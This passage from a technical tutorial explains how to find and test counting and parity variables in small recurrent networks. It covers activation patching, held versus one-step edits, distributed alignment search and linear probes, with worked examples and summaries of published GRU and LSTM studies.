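3. Let the network read the remaining bits, and measure its accuracy at each count again.

Zero is a poor replacement value for the saturating counter, because the unit is at zero when it has read no ones. Setting it to zero therefore resets the count, and the unit resumes counting from there. The average also corresponds to a particular count. If all counts from 0 to 20 are equally common, the unit's average value is 0.576, which is close to its value for eight ones. With either replacement, the experimenter can predict a specific wrong answer as well as a loss of accuracy.

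A loss of accuracy after ablation doesn't by itself show that the unit holds the count. In the earlier example, the output layer subtracts a position unit from a unit holding the count plus the position, so ablating the position unit also ruins the answer. Patching in values from another run at the same step can distinguish the two units. Patching the position unit doesn't change the answer, while patching the other unit changes it by the difference in counts between the runs.

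### Patching from a run with another count

In patching, the experimenter copies the unit's value from one run, the source, into another, the target. The target network then continues normally:

```
run the source sequence and store h_source after step s
run the target sequence up to step t
replace h[unit] with h_source[unit]
read bits t+1, ..., T with the usual updates
predicted output = count in source at s + ones in target after t
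```

Take the target sequence 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1, which has five ones. After step 4 its count is two. If the source is 1 1 1 1, the patch raises the count to four, and the three ones still to come should bring the answer to seven. The experimenter should write down this prediction before running the network. A change in the output alone would be much weaker evidence, since damage to the network could also cause one.

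Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs whose output matches the prediction exactly. Pairs with equal counts inflate it. After 20 fair random bits, two sequences have the same count 12.5% of the time, and the predicted answer for such a pair is the one the network would have given without the patch. An accurate network that ignores the unit would therefore score 12.5% with these pairs included and zero without them. It also helps to record how far the answer moved as a share of the predicted change. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for a similar measure, this share can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way, or above 1 if it overshoots.

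The source and target can be at different steps. Suppose the unit holds the number of ones minus the number of zeros, and the network gets the count by adding the position from elsewhere and halving the sum. Patching from the source 1 1 1 1 would still give seven, so this patch cannot distinguish that explanation from one in which the unit holds the count. The six-bit source 1 1 0 1 0 1 also has four ones, but its difference is only two. The rest of the target raises the difference to four, so the answer would be (4 + 8)/2 = 6, whereas a unit that holds the count would still give seven.

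Copying a value into the unit is safer than adding a fixed amount to its current value. Adding 0.1 to the saturating counter corresponds to one extra 1 bit at a count of zero but about three at a count of ten. Csordás and colleagues faced a related problem when they replaced stored symbols in a GRU's hidden state. They had to scale each edit according to the symbol's position in the sequence.

### One-step edits and held units

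An edit to a recurrent network also affects every later step. The experimenter can change the unit once and let it update normally, or hold it at the new value until the end. For the saturating counter and the eight-bit target above, the two methods should give different answers:

| Edit after step 4 | Final answer, edited once | Final answer, held |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 3 | 0 |
| Set to the average, 0.576 | 11 | 8 |
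| Copy from 1 1 1 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy from 0 0 1 1 | 5 | 2 |

Holding a unit stops it from counting, so even copying the correct value gives a wrong answer, as in the last row. The one-step edit is a better test of memory because the network has to carry the false count forward by itself.

Comparing the two edits also helps distinguish the counter from a unit that only copies it. Suppose a second unit recomputes its value from the counter at every bit, and the output layer reads this copy. Editing the copy once changes the answer at that step, but the network restores the correct value at the next step. Holding the copy changes every answer from then on. Both units would have excellent tuning curves, but a single edit has a lasting effect only if it is made to the counter. The experimenter should record the output after every remaining bit, since the final answer alone would miss a brief effect.

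Other units can also keep the old count after an edit, which weakens the edit's effect without undoing it. If the network has two identical saturating counters and the output layer reads their average, patching one from two to four gives a final answer of six instead of seven. The patch has only half its full effect, even though the network uses the unit as expected. Patching both counters gives seven.

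*InversionView* (2024) used combined patches to test whether one activation gets its information from another in a transformer trained to count characters. It measured the effect of each patch with others already in place. Once one activation was patched, patching a later one had almost no effect, and the reverse was also true. This showed that the later activation got its information from the earlier one. If the two had contributed separately to the answer, the second patch would also have had an effect.

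### States the network never reaches by itself

Patching one unit combines its value from one run with the other units' values from another, and the network may never produce that combination. For example, in the three-unit GRU from earlier, the fading memory C is at 0.163 after 1 0 1 0. Copying in counter A's value from 1 1 1 1 sets A to 0.344 but leaves C at 0.163. No four-bit sequence leads to this state, because the only one with four ones, 1 1 1 1, also puts C at 0.344.

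Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single units almost unavoidably produces states outside the natural ones. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the centre. With enough pairs, patching single coordinates will produce such states unless the natural states form a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that each unit can vary over its whole range regardless of the other units' values.

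An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if the rest of the network does not respond to what is unusual about it. The three-unit GRU has no recurrent weights, so the mismatch between A and C does not matter if the output layer reads only A. A more serious problem is that an edit can produce the predicted output, and so seem to confirm the hypothesis, through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues constructed a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changed the decision as expected. But for one input, the new decision came entirely from a unit that was silent for every natural input.

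They also found that an edit could look correct in one context and fail in another. In an extension of the same example, the edited state gave the expected class until a separate context value rose above 0.75, and then it gave a third class. Without the edit, the context value would have had to exceed 1 to produce that third class. For a GRU that reads bits, the context includes the bits still to come, so each patch needs to be tested with several continuations, including long runs of zeros and of ones.

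Grant, Han and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states lie from natural ones. With a complete set of recorded states, the experimenter can find the nearest natural state with the intended count and compare its distance from the patched state with the usual distances between natural states. It is also worth checking whether a gate that is shut in every natural state opens after the patch, because the result may then depend on an unnatural mechanism. Source sequences that differ from the target by one flipped bit usually produce smaller mismatches, but they test only a change of one in the count.

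### Controls

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on inputs that were not used to form the hypothesis, and patches of unrelated states. It warns that a patch may move correlated variables together and that several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. Three controls are especially useful for a counting unit.

As a control for a single candidate unit, the experimenter can apply the same patches to every other unit in turn. For a candidate group, the controls are random groups of the same size. Some control units have nearly the same value in the source and the target, so patching them changes almost nothing. The comparison is fairer if it includes controls whose values change by about as much as the candidate's.

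Patching the unit's value from 0 0 1 1 into 1 0 1 0 should leave the answer unchanged, because both sequences contain two ones. The fading memory differs between them, so a shift in the answer would suggest that the unit also carries information about order that the network uses. Pairs with equal counts need a separate score.

If the network also reports the last bit or the position, editing the unit to change the count should not affect those answers. Antverg and Belinkov's measure for language applies the same idea by requiring the grammatical form to change while the underlying word stays the same. In a one-directional GRU, outputs before the edited step must also remain identical, so any difference there is a coding error.

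The experimenter can also use patching to correct the network's mistakes. If the unit's error matches the network's, replacing the unit's value with its usual value for the true count should correct the answer. A successful correction shows that the unit's wrong value affected the answer, which the correlation between the two errors could not show.

### Counting units in a trained GRU

In *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) edited groups of counting units in a GRU network trained on text. One GRU, the encoder, read a line of text followed by a word and a position. Its final state became the starting state of a second GRU, the decoder, which had to write the next line with that word at that position. The network had no attention mechanism, so the decoder received the word and the position only through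 the hidden state. The network placed the word correctly 98.5% of the time on text from Project Gutenberg and 98.1% on song lyrics.

Lee and colleagues searched for units in three stages, using the 50 most common words and positions 1 to 13. They first trained a linear classifier to distinguish hidden states, for instance by the number of steps left before the word was due. If its training accuracy exceeded 95%, they repeatedly removed the least useful units to get a smaller set of candidates. They then filtered the candidates with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each unit contributes to an output:

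```
score_i = (h_i − baseline_i) × average slope of the output with
          respect to unit i, between the baseline and h
```

Here the output was the probability that the network wrote the word at the right position. Finally, the researchers replaced the remaining units' values and checked whether the network behaved as predicted.

They found four kinds of groups, with a separate set for each word. Storing units held the word's identity almost unchanged until one step before it was due. Counting units jumped to a low value when the encoder read the position, with a larger jump for later positions. They then climbed at a roughly constant rate to about the same high value, where they activated the triggering units. Some counting units moved in the opposite direction. Triggering units changed sharply one step before the word was due, and outputting units then gave the word the highest probability.

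| Group | Share of units | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 15–25% | Set to zero one step before the word was due | Accuracy fell to 10.7% on lyrics and 20.0% on Gutenberg |
| Storing | 15–25% | Replaced with values from the previous step | Accuracy was 87.9% and 83.3% |
| Counting | About 20% | Replaced with values from one to three steps earlier | Word came that many steps late in about 99% of cases |
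| Triggering | 15–25% | Given their final values too early | Word came early in at least 90% of cases |
| Outputting | About 20% | Set to zero when the word was due | Accuracy fell to nearly 0% |
| All except outputting | About 80% | Set to zero when the word was due | Accuracy was 99.9% |

The result for the counting units is the closest to a test of a running count. Lee and colleagues predicted the exact delay, and it occurred almost every time, even though the other 80% or so of the units kept their current values and could have conflicted with the edit.

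Lee and colleagues also traced how the triggering units act through the gates. When they removed the triggering units' influence for the word "i", the average reset gate of the storing units fell from 0.860 to 0.594, so less of the stored word reached the candidates. The outputting units' update gates fell from 0.933 to 0.590, so those units replaced less of their old values. (Lee and colleagues use the opposite convention and report 0.067 and 0.410.) The triggering units therefore help the stored word reach the output at the right moment.

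This is good evidence that a trained GRU can count with a subset of its units, but it does not identify a single counting unit. Each group contains about a fifth of the hidden state, and groups can overlap. Lee and colleagues suggest that their results explain how a GRU can count even though individual units do not seem to correlate strongly with the count. They did not report testing counting units one at a time. Removing units from the group until the delay no longer occurs would show how few units can produce it.

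The network also counted down the remaining steps, so its counter had to move at every step, whereas a counter of ones has to respond to one input and ignore the other. When Lee and colleagues replaced the decoder's inputs with random words, accuracy was still 98.0%. The counter's even pace also differs from the shrinking steps that Fun and colleagues saw in their two-unit GRU, although averaging over many units could hide shrinking steps in some of them.

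Screening by training accuracy is weak because a linear classifier with about as many units as samples can fit even random labels. The later edits partly make up for this. If the classifier had picked irrelevant units by overfitting, copying their earlier values would probably not have delayed the word.

A more important gap is that the main text reports no comparison with random groups of the same size, so it doesn't show whether other fifths of the units would have the same effect as the selected fifth. Because the decoder barely depends on its inputs, copying its whole hidden state from two steps earlier would delay the word by two steps almost automatically. If the network writes the word only once all of its units have reached the right values, setting any large group back to its earlier values might also delay the word. The test on the outputting units comes closer to such a control,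 since setting all the other units to zero left accuracy at 99.9%.

### Predicting where the network errs

An explanation of how a network counts should also predict its mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, applies a demanding version of this standard in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC judges an explanation by how well it estimates the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. It compares the estimate's error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

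The smallest recurrent network that ARC discusses has two ReLU units and ten parameters. It reads two random numbers and reports which is smaller. Near the line where the two numbers are equal, its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the weights determine a₀ and a₁. A perfect network would have a₀ = a₁. In the trained one, they differ by about one part in 2^11, so its decision boundary is slightly tilted. The tilt is half that relative difference, in radians, and creates a thin wedge of errors on each side of the origin. Since the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, the error rate is:

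```
2 × (1/2) × 2^−11 / (2π) ≈ 1 in 13,000
```

This closely matches the measured rate. Estimating it that accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence by adding up, in bits, the surprise of each fact that the explanation takes from the weights without deriving it. For the ten-parameter network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the near equality of a₀ and a₁ in two regions. ARC considers the network fully understood because training plausibly had to select the weights to about that precision.

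Larger networks are much harder to understand. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers. It does not understand one with 16 units and 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC can describe several of this network's units, but that is not enough to explain the whole network, even at this size. One unit holds approximately the largest number before the latest one (or zero if none is positive), and another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. But 11 of the 16 units remain largely unexplained, most of them densely connected, and ARC has not been able to use what it knows to estimate the network's accuracy well.

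ARC's later paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), gives estimates that beat sampling for wide, untrained networks without recurrence. That year, ARC launched a contest to improve these methods. AIcrowd, the contest's co-organiser, calls producing such methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

For a GRU that reads 20 bits, running all of the roughly one million sequences gives the exact accuracy, so an estimate has no practical advantage in speed. It is still a good test of the explanation. Suppose an experimenter finds a saturating counter whose update gate is 0.1 after a one but leaks slightly after a zero, at 0.0067. After c ones and k zeros, its distance from 1 is 0.9^c × 0.9933^k. Suppose also that the output layer chooses the count whose leak-free value is nearest. It will choose the next count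 up once the zeros have shrunk the distance by more than 5%:

```
0.9933^k < 0.95    when k ≥ 8
```

The network should therefore count correctly on 20-bit sequences with 13 or more ones, and give an answer exactly one too high on all others. On fair random bits, its accuracy should be 13.2%. A trained output layer would probably compensate for some of the leak, but the experimenter can read that layer's actual boundaries from the weights and repeat the calculation. If the network then fails at different counts from those predicted, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if the unit passed the patching tests.

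## When the count is spread over several units

Patching can fail even on units that look like good counters. Grant and colleagues trained a 20-unit LSTM to read a number of items and then produce the same number of responses. Two of its units followed the count, so copying both their values from one run into another should have transferred it. The network behaved as predicted in only 39.9% of trials, and its errors showed no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one. They also learned a single direction in the same network's state, which is a weighted combination of units. When they copied the value along that direction instead, the network behaved as predicted in 82.6% of trials.

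The two units carried part of the count. If the researchers sampled runs and steps uniformly, as they describe, the source and target had equal counts in about 8% of pairs, so a network unaffected by the copied values would have scored about 8%.

The comparison also favours the learned direction. The researchers picked the two units by eye from the 190 possible pairs in a 20-unit network, but they trained the direction specifically to make such copies succeed. The LSTM's memory cell may also have affected the comparison. For learned directions in LSTMs, Grant and colleagues joined the hidden state h and the cell c into one vector, but they describe the two copied units only as part of h. If they didn't change c, each unit's cell kept its old value and carried it into the next step.

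This complication does not arise in GRUs. Grant and colleagues also copied units one at a time in their recurrent networks, including GRUs, and describe this as less effective than copying along learned directions.

### How two units can hide a counter

Suppose a GRU has read 20 bits and holds two quantities. One is the count n. The other, s, is a memory of the last five bits, read as a binary number from 0 to 31 with the most recent bit first. The GRU stores them in two units as follows:

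```
unit 1 = 0.02 · (n + s)
unit 2 = 0.02 · (n − s)
```

The two units sum to 0.04n, a perfect counter with even steps, but neither unit looks like a counter on its own. In a set of sequences where every count from 5 to 15 occurs equally often with every pattern of the last five bits, each unit has a correlation of 0.32 with the count. This is below 0.35, the corrected threshold for the best of 128 units and 100 sequences. The count explains 10.5% of each unit's variance. A decoder that receives only one unit gives the right count 11.9% of the time, compared with 9.1% for guessing.

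If unit 1 is plotted against unit 2, rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the count along one new axis and the recent bits along the other. The rotation doesn't change the distances between states, so the network holds the same information before and after. The scores are poor only because they are computed along the original axes.

Patching single units also gives misleading results here. Suppose the target sequence has eight ones and ends in 0 1 0 1 0, so s is 10, while the source has twelve ones and ends in 0 0 1 0 1, so s is 20. If the output layer reads the count from the sum, the possible edits give:

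| Values copied from the source | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Recent bits (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8 | 10 |
| Unit 1 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 15 | 17 |
| Unit 2 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 5 | 13 |
| Both units | 0.64 | −0.16 | 12 | 20 |
| The sum only | 0.44 | 0.04 | 12 | 10 |

Copying either unit alone gives a count that neither sequence has. Copying both gives the right count but also overwrites the memory of recent bits. Only the last edit changes the count without changing anything else.

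A GRU applies its gates and tanh to each unit separately, which somewhat favors learning a counter in one unit. But the output layer can read a weighted sum of units as easily as a single unit. Three methods look for such sums, and they differ in how much the experimenter must assume about what the network is tracking.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the states along the first two components often shows their overall arrangement.

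The count may not be the largest component. In the two-unit example, the first component is the memory of recent bits, which accounts for 89.5% of the variance, and the second is the count, which accounts for the other 10.5%. In a larger network, the count could be the tenth component.

It helps to average all the states with the same count before the analysis. In the balanced set, s has the same mean at every count, so the averages differ only in the count and lie on a straight line. This fails with fair random bits because sequences with many ones tend to have more ones among their last five bits, so the memory of those bits also varies with the count.

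T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used this kind of averaging on transformers reading text with regular line breaks, where the count was the number of characters since the last break. In six of the seven models, the first three components explained at least 93.9% of the variance of the averages, which followed a curve in order of the count. A GRU could also produce a curve if it had several saturating counters with different gates. The fast counters would level off while the slow ones were still rising, so the path would bend and no single component would capture it.

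### Linear probes

A linear probe uses the correct counts. It predicts the count as a weighted sum of all the units plus a constant, with the weights that give the smallest squared error:

```
predicted count = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + ... + w_m·h_m + b
```

In the two-unit example, both weights are 25 and the constant is 0. Because the probe is fitted to the count directly, it finds the right direction even when the count accounts for little of the variance. The cautions about control tasks and untrained networks matter more here than for a single unit, because the probe has a weight for every unit.

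A good probe does not settle how to edit the count. In the earlier example, one unit holds the count plus the position, another holds the position alone, and the probe's weights on them are 1 and −1. When the count changes and the position does not, only the first unit changes. If the experimenter instead moves the state along the probe's weights, adding 0.5 to the first unit and subtracting 0.5 from the second, the probe's reading rises by one as intended, but the stored position falls by 0.5. In a recurrent network, that error could affect every later step.

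### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions by their effect on the output. The experimenter proposes a simple program that might describe the network, such as "add one to the count whenever the bit is 1". DAS then looks for a part of the hidden state that behaves like the program's count when copied between runs.

The edit itself has three steps. It rotates the source and target states, replaces some of the target's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back:

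```
h_new = R⁻¹ · ( (1 − D)·R·h_target + D·R·h_source )
```

R is the rotation matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 for each one to keep. If R is the identity and D contains a single 1, the edit simply copies one unit. In the two-unit example, rotating by 45 degrees and replacing one coordinate produces the last row of the table.

The rotation starts out random, and the experimenter trains it while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a GRU that counts ones, the procedure is:

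```
repeat:
    choose a source run and step s, and a target run and step t
    replace the chosen coordinates of h_target, as above
    let the GRU read the target's remaining bits
    wanted answer = count in source at s + ones in target after t
    adjust R so that the GRU's answer moves closer to the wanted one
```

The proposed program determines the target answer, which is usually one the GRU would not have given without the edit. Training finds the rotation that makes the GRU give the target answer most often. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of runs.

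In Grant and colleagues' task, the count is the number of responses still due. Suppose the source run has seen two items and produced one response, while the target has seen three items and produced one. After the edit, the target network should produce one more response instead of two, and then stop. Grant and colleagues required every remaining output to be right, as in their accuracy tests. They trained each rotation on 10,000 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others.

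New pairs are essential because a rotation has many adjustable numbers: 2,016 for a GRU with 64 units and 8,128 for one with 128.

### The counting variable in trained GRUs

Grant and colleagues used three versions of the task, each with 1 to 20 items. The first had three types of items, all different from the response. The second had one type of item. In the third, items and responses were the same token. Their standard GRU had 128 units.

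They compared two programs that solve all three versions. The first keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response until it reaches zero. The second counts the items and the responses separately and stops when the two counts match. Both also record whether the network is still receiving items or has begun to respond. With a rotation, the GRUs scored as follows:

| Quantity replaced | Program | Three item types | One item type | Items same as responses |
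|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses still due | One count | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| Items seen | Two counts | 48.1% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| Responses made | Two counts | 41.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |

In the first two versions, the GRUs therefore behaved much more like the program with one rising and falling count. For comparison, the researchers searched for the same count in transformers, which recomputed it from the whole sequence at each step instead of carrying it forward. The rotation could not find a running count in these networks, where the scores were only 11% to 13%, close to the 8% expected if the edit had no effect.

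In an earlier study, *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count*, Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with much smaller GRUs. They trained five GRUs with 20 units each on the version with three item types. They replaced ten rotated coordinates at a time and tested the rotation only on totals that neither the GRU nor the rotation had trained on. The single count reached 94%, compared with 40% and 35% for the two separate counts. In the version where items and responses were the same token, the single count reached 52%.

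These results show that a group of coordinates carries the count, but the group can be large. The 2024 study replaced half of the hidden state, although accuracy changed little between about five and 15 coordinates. For the 128-unit GRUs, Grant and colleagues tried 16 and 64 coordinates and reported the better of the two scores. Tests on groups this large do not identify a single coordinate that acts as the counter.

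In the 2025 experiments, wider GRUs tended to score higher. Grant and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that with more units the directions for two variables are more likely to be at right angles, which a rotation requires. If they are right, a small GRU that is easy to inspect unit by unit may be harder to divide into separate variables.

Accuracy also fell gradually as the counts grew and as the source and target counts moved further apart. The pairs used to train the rotation, like the GRU's training data, contained mostly small counts. Under uniform sampling, about 15% of the sampled states have a count of one and about one in 800 has a count of twenty, so only a dozen or so of 10,000 training pairs would have had a source count of twenty.

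The decline may have two other causes. A trial with a large count requires more correct outputs in a row, so the same error rate per step makes more trials fail. And if the GRU's steps get smaller at higher counts, as in a saturating counter, neighbouring large counts lie close together, so a small inaccuracy in the edit can turn one into the other. Grant and colleagues call the variables "symbol-like" because they work much like a number stored by a program, but less reliably for some values than for others.

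Both studies also tracked the count through training. In the 2025 paper, DAS accuracy began to rise and levelled off at similar times to task accuracy. In the 2024 study, DAS accuracy rose slightly earlier than task accuracy, and it kept changing after the GRUs had mastered the task. Versions of a GRU that perform equally well can therefore give different DAS scores.

### Maps that find too much

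A rotation can separate two variables only if the network stores them at right angles, which it may not do. In the example where one unit holds the count plus the position, increasing the count moves the state along (1, 0) and increasing the position moves it along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, and rotating the axes doesn't change that angle, so no rotation can put the count and the position on separate axes.

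Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with a linear map that can also stretch the space, which lets it separate variables stored in directions that are not at right angles. In GRUs that used the same token for items and responses, the score for the single count rose from 37.0% to 99.1%. Someone who tried only a rotation would have concluded that these GRUs kept no such count.

The flexible map also worked when it replaced only one coordinate. For GRUs trained on three item types, one direction reached 94.4%, about the same as the rotation reached with at least 16 coordinates. In the GRUs that used a single token for both purposes, one direction reached 68.0%. The direction in the 20-unit LSTM also came from a linear map. Its value moved in nearly even steps as items arrived, took an extra step at the signal to respond, jumped back two steps at the first response, and then stepped down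 to zero. Many of the LSTM's units contributed both to this direction and to the one that recorded whether the LSTM had begun to respond.

But the linear map raised the scores of the rival program as well:

| Quantity replaced | Program | Three item types | One item type | Items same as responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses still due | One count | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Items seen | Two counts | 91.7% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
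| Responses made | Two counts | 92.2% | 98.9% | 98.1% |

In two of the three versions, both programs scored above 95% on the same GRUs. If one counter and two counters both fit, a high score is weak evidence for either.

Grant and colleagues point out that the number of responses still due equals the number of items minus the number of responses made. A linear map can do this subtraction, so it may be able to compute one program's variables from the other's.

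A short calculation shows how this could happen. Let c be the number of responses still due and r the number made. Suppose the state is c·u + r·v, where u and v are two directions at right angles, and the network decides when to stop from c alone. The number of items, d, equals c + r, so the same state can be written in two ways:

```
state = c·u + r·v
      = d·u + r·(v − u)
```

Suppose the network has read five items and made two responses on the target, so c is 3. On the source it has read eight and made one, so c is 7. Replacing c in the first form gives 7u + 2v, and the network makes seven more responses, as the program with one count predicts. Replacing d in the second form gives 8u + 2(v − u) = 6u + 2v, and the network makes six more responses, as the program with two counts predicts, because eight items minus two responses leaves six. Both programs pass, although the network uses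 only c to decide when to stop.

A rotation allows the first form but not the second, because u and v − u are not at right angles. So its bias toward the single count depends on both which quantities the network holds and how it arranges them. The calculation also requires the state to keep some trace of r. If the state held only c, the number of items would be lost after the first response, and the second edit would often fail. The high scores for the two-count program therefore suggest that the GRUs stored how far they had progressed, whether or not they used that information.

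Grant and colleagues also tested whether a linear map would make any program fit. They used a third program, partly inspired by a plot of one GRU's first two principal components, that always fills a fixed interval during the responses. After five items, for instance, each response fills a fifth of it. With the linear map, this program scored better than with a rotation but clearly worse than the program with one count. They tested it on one GRU from the version with three item types and one from the version with a single shared token.

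This test counters the broad objection that a linear map can fit everything, but it doesn't help to choose between one count and two. The third program's progress depends on the number of responses divided by the number of items. No weighted sum of the two numbers can reproduce that ratio in general, so a linear map had less chance of fitting it.

The same ambiguity can arise with bits. If a GRU's state contains any two of the count, the position and the difference between ones and zeros, a linear map can recover the third. An experimenter who uses such a map to test for a running count should also test for the difference, with the same number of replaced coordinates. If both fit, the state contains enough information for both descriptions, and the experimenter cannot tell from the edits which one the GRU uses.

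### Counting beyond the training range

A count stored along a straight line could in principle extend past the numbers seen in training. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* describes networks that did this to a limited extent. They were trained on problems that required counts of up to 5 and also solved problems that required counts of up to 9. They did so by updating a running total, which they reported at every step and received back as an input.

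Their states formed two number lines, in which neighbouring numbers had neighbouring states. The network used one line to retrieve the starting value quickly and the other to count slowly from there. Activity drifted continuously along the line, and response time grew in proportion to the length of the count. The network generalised best when activity stayed within ranges that it had reached in training and where its response was linear.

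This fits the near-linear counter described earlier, whose steps are even at first and shrink as tanh begins to flatten. However, a GRU that reads bits and reports only at the end has a harder task, because it never receives its running total as input. An experimenter could look for a number line in such a GRU by fitting a direction on counts up to ten, then checking whether higher counts continue along it at the same spacing and whether edits along it still produce the right answers.

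Some networks store a count in a form that does not suit a single direction. In several open transformers, T-Tech found features that are each active around a particular position in the line of text. Their tuning curves are hill-shaped, with peaks spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 149. The automaton that Korsky and Berwick built from a GRU stores its state in a similar way.

In a simple version of such a code, there are 21 units, one for each count from 0 to 20. The current count's unit is at 1 and the others are at 0. A linear probe with weights 0, 1, 2, ..., 20 reads the count perfectly. If an experimenter shifts the state along the direction of those weights to change a count of 3 into a 7, the probe's reading becomes exactly 7, but no unit changes by more than 0.03, and the unit for 3 is still the only one near 1. If the next update depends on which unit is active, the network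 will continue counting from 3. Moving the state properly from any count to any other requires a 20-dimensional subspace, although the probe reads the count along a single direction.

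## Reading other variables: parity, stored symbols and steps remaining

The methods for recording, scoring and editing a unit also apply to variables other than the running count. But a score designed to find a staircase can miss a variable that a single unit encodes perfectly, and some variables have no unit or direction of their own.

### A unit that flips on every one

*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) notes that a recurrent network could compute parity by flipping an internal switch. A single GRU unit can act as this switch. Let the update gate open fully when the bit is 1 and shut when it is 0, keep the reset gate open, and give the candidate a weight of −3 from the unit itself, with no input weight or bias. A zero then leaves the unit alone, and a one gives

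```
h_t = tanh(−3 · h_(t−1))
```

If the unit starts at 0.995, the first 1 changes it to tanh(−2.985) = −0.995 and the second changes it back. On the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1, its values are −0.995, −0.995, 0.995, −0.995, −0.995 and 0.995, so it is positive whenever the count of 1s is even.

The starting value can't be zero, because tanh(0) is 0 and the unit would stay there. PyTorch starts the hidden state at zero, but the network can move the unit off zero by reading a start token before the first bit or by learning a small bias in the candidate. With a bias of 0.1, a unit that starts at zero takes the values 0.100, −0.196, 0.598, −0.934 and 0.994 over the first five ones. Its sign gives the correct parity from the first one, although positive now means odd.

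Any other starting value also leads to ±0.995. From 0.5, the next three values are −0.905, 0.991 and −0.995. Near ±0.995, each of these updates shrinks an error in the unit's value to about 3% of its size, so the parity unit would also work with a self-weight of −2 or −4. The near-linear counter does not shrink errors this way and needs a self-weight very close to 1.

The unit also works with an imperfect gate. On a 1, the gate only has to be more than half open. If it leaks by 0.0067 on each 0, the unit falls from 0.995 to about 0.44 after fifty 0s in a row, but its sign is still correct, and the next 1 takes it to −0.87. The same leak would move a saturating counter by several steps.

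Ablating this parity unit by setting it to zero stops it permanently, so the network's later answers are no better than chance, whereas a saturating counter set to zero only restarts its count. Reversing the parity unit's sign is more informative, because it should reverse the answer at every later step.

### Why a search for counters misses it

Let s be 1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd, so that the unit's value is 0.995·s. With fair bits, s averages zero at every step from the first. Each bit x_i contributes a factor of −1 to s if it is a one and 1 if it is a zero. The bits are independent, so for each of them:

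```
average of x_i · s = (average of x_i · its own factor) × (averages of the other factors)
                   = −1/2 × 0 × 0 × ...
                   = 0    if t ≥ 2
```

The count is the sum of the bits, so its covariance with s is also zero, except at step 1, where there are no other factors and the correlation between the unit and the count is −1. From step 2 on, the correlation is exactly zero, so a search that ranks units by their correlation with the count would put a perfect parity unit at the bottom.

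The reverse search, for parity, fails in the same way because a unit that counts in equal steps has zero correlation with parity, even though the count determines the parity. An experimenter who suspects either variable should score units against both and plot each unit's tuning curve, which zigzags if the unit tracks parity.

Parity is easier to confirm than the count in one respect. The calculation shows that parity is uncorrelated with each individual bit, and so with any weighted sum of bits. A fading memory of recent bits, such as the one in an untrained GRU with small weights, therefore has a correlation of about zero with parity, as does a clock. A correlation of 0.8 with parity is much stronger evidence of learning than a correlation of 0.8 with the count.

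### GRUs trained on parity-like tasks

Xu trained a 16-unit GRU to predict the next bit in 64-bit strings of simulated quantum measurements. In the simplest version of these strings, the last bit equals the parity of the 32 odd-numbered bits, so a network could predict it by keeping one bit in memory. Xu instead used rotated measurements, which weaken this dependence. As the number of training strings rose from 512 to 8,192, the median error in the GRU's next-bit probabilities fell from 0.108 to 0.011.

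Xu evaluated the GRU's predictions and the strings it generated but reported no measurement of its hidden state, so the results don't show whether any unit holds a parity. The accurate predictions also don't require a parity that spans the whole string, because by a bound that Xu quotes, the first bit of the rotated strings can add at most 0.02 bits of information about the last bit once the 62 bits between them are known, compared with a full bit in the simplest version.

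The definition of the variable also matters here. Suppose a unit tracked the parity of only the bits at odd positions. With fair bits, its correlation with the parity of all the bits would be zero from step 2 on, so a search for ordinary parity would miss it too.

Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, looked inside a GRU on a related task. Each sequence had 100 symbols, with a 0 or 1 at each end and 98 filler symbols between them, and the network had to report the parity of the two ends. A ten-unit GRU trained only on these sequences stayed near chance on new ones. When 40% of the training sequences had both informative symbols among the last ten, another GRU reached 100% accuracy on sequences with those symbols at opposite ends at around epoch 60.

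In the successful run, the average update gate became more closed on filler and more open on the informative symbols, and the hidden state changed less and less on filler. In the failed run, the gates did not differ clearly between the two kinds of symbol. These measurements come from one run of each kind. Fan and colleagues also averaged the gates over all ten units, so the average may not show whether one unit held the answer or all ten each held part of it. In the long-distance sequences, the network could also store the first symbol and combine it with the last, without keeping a running parity.

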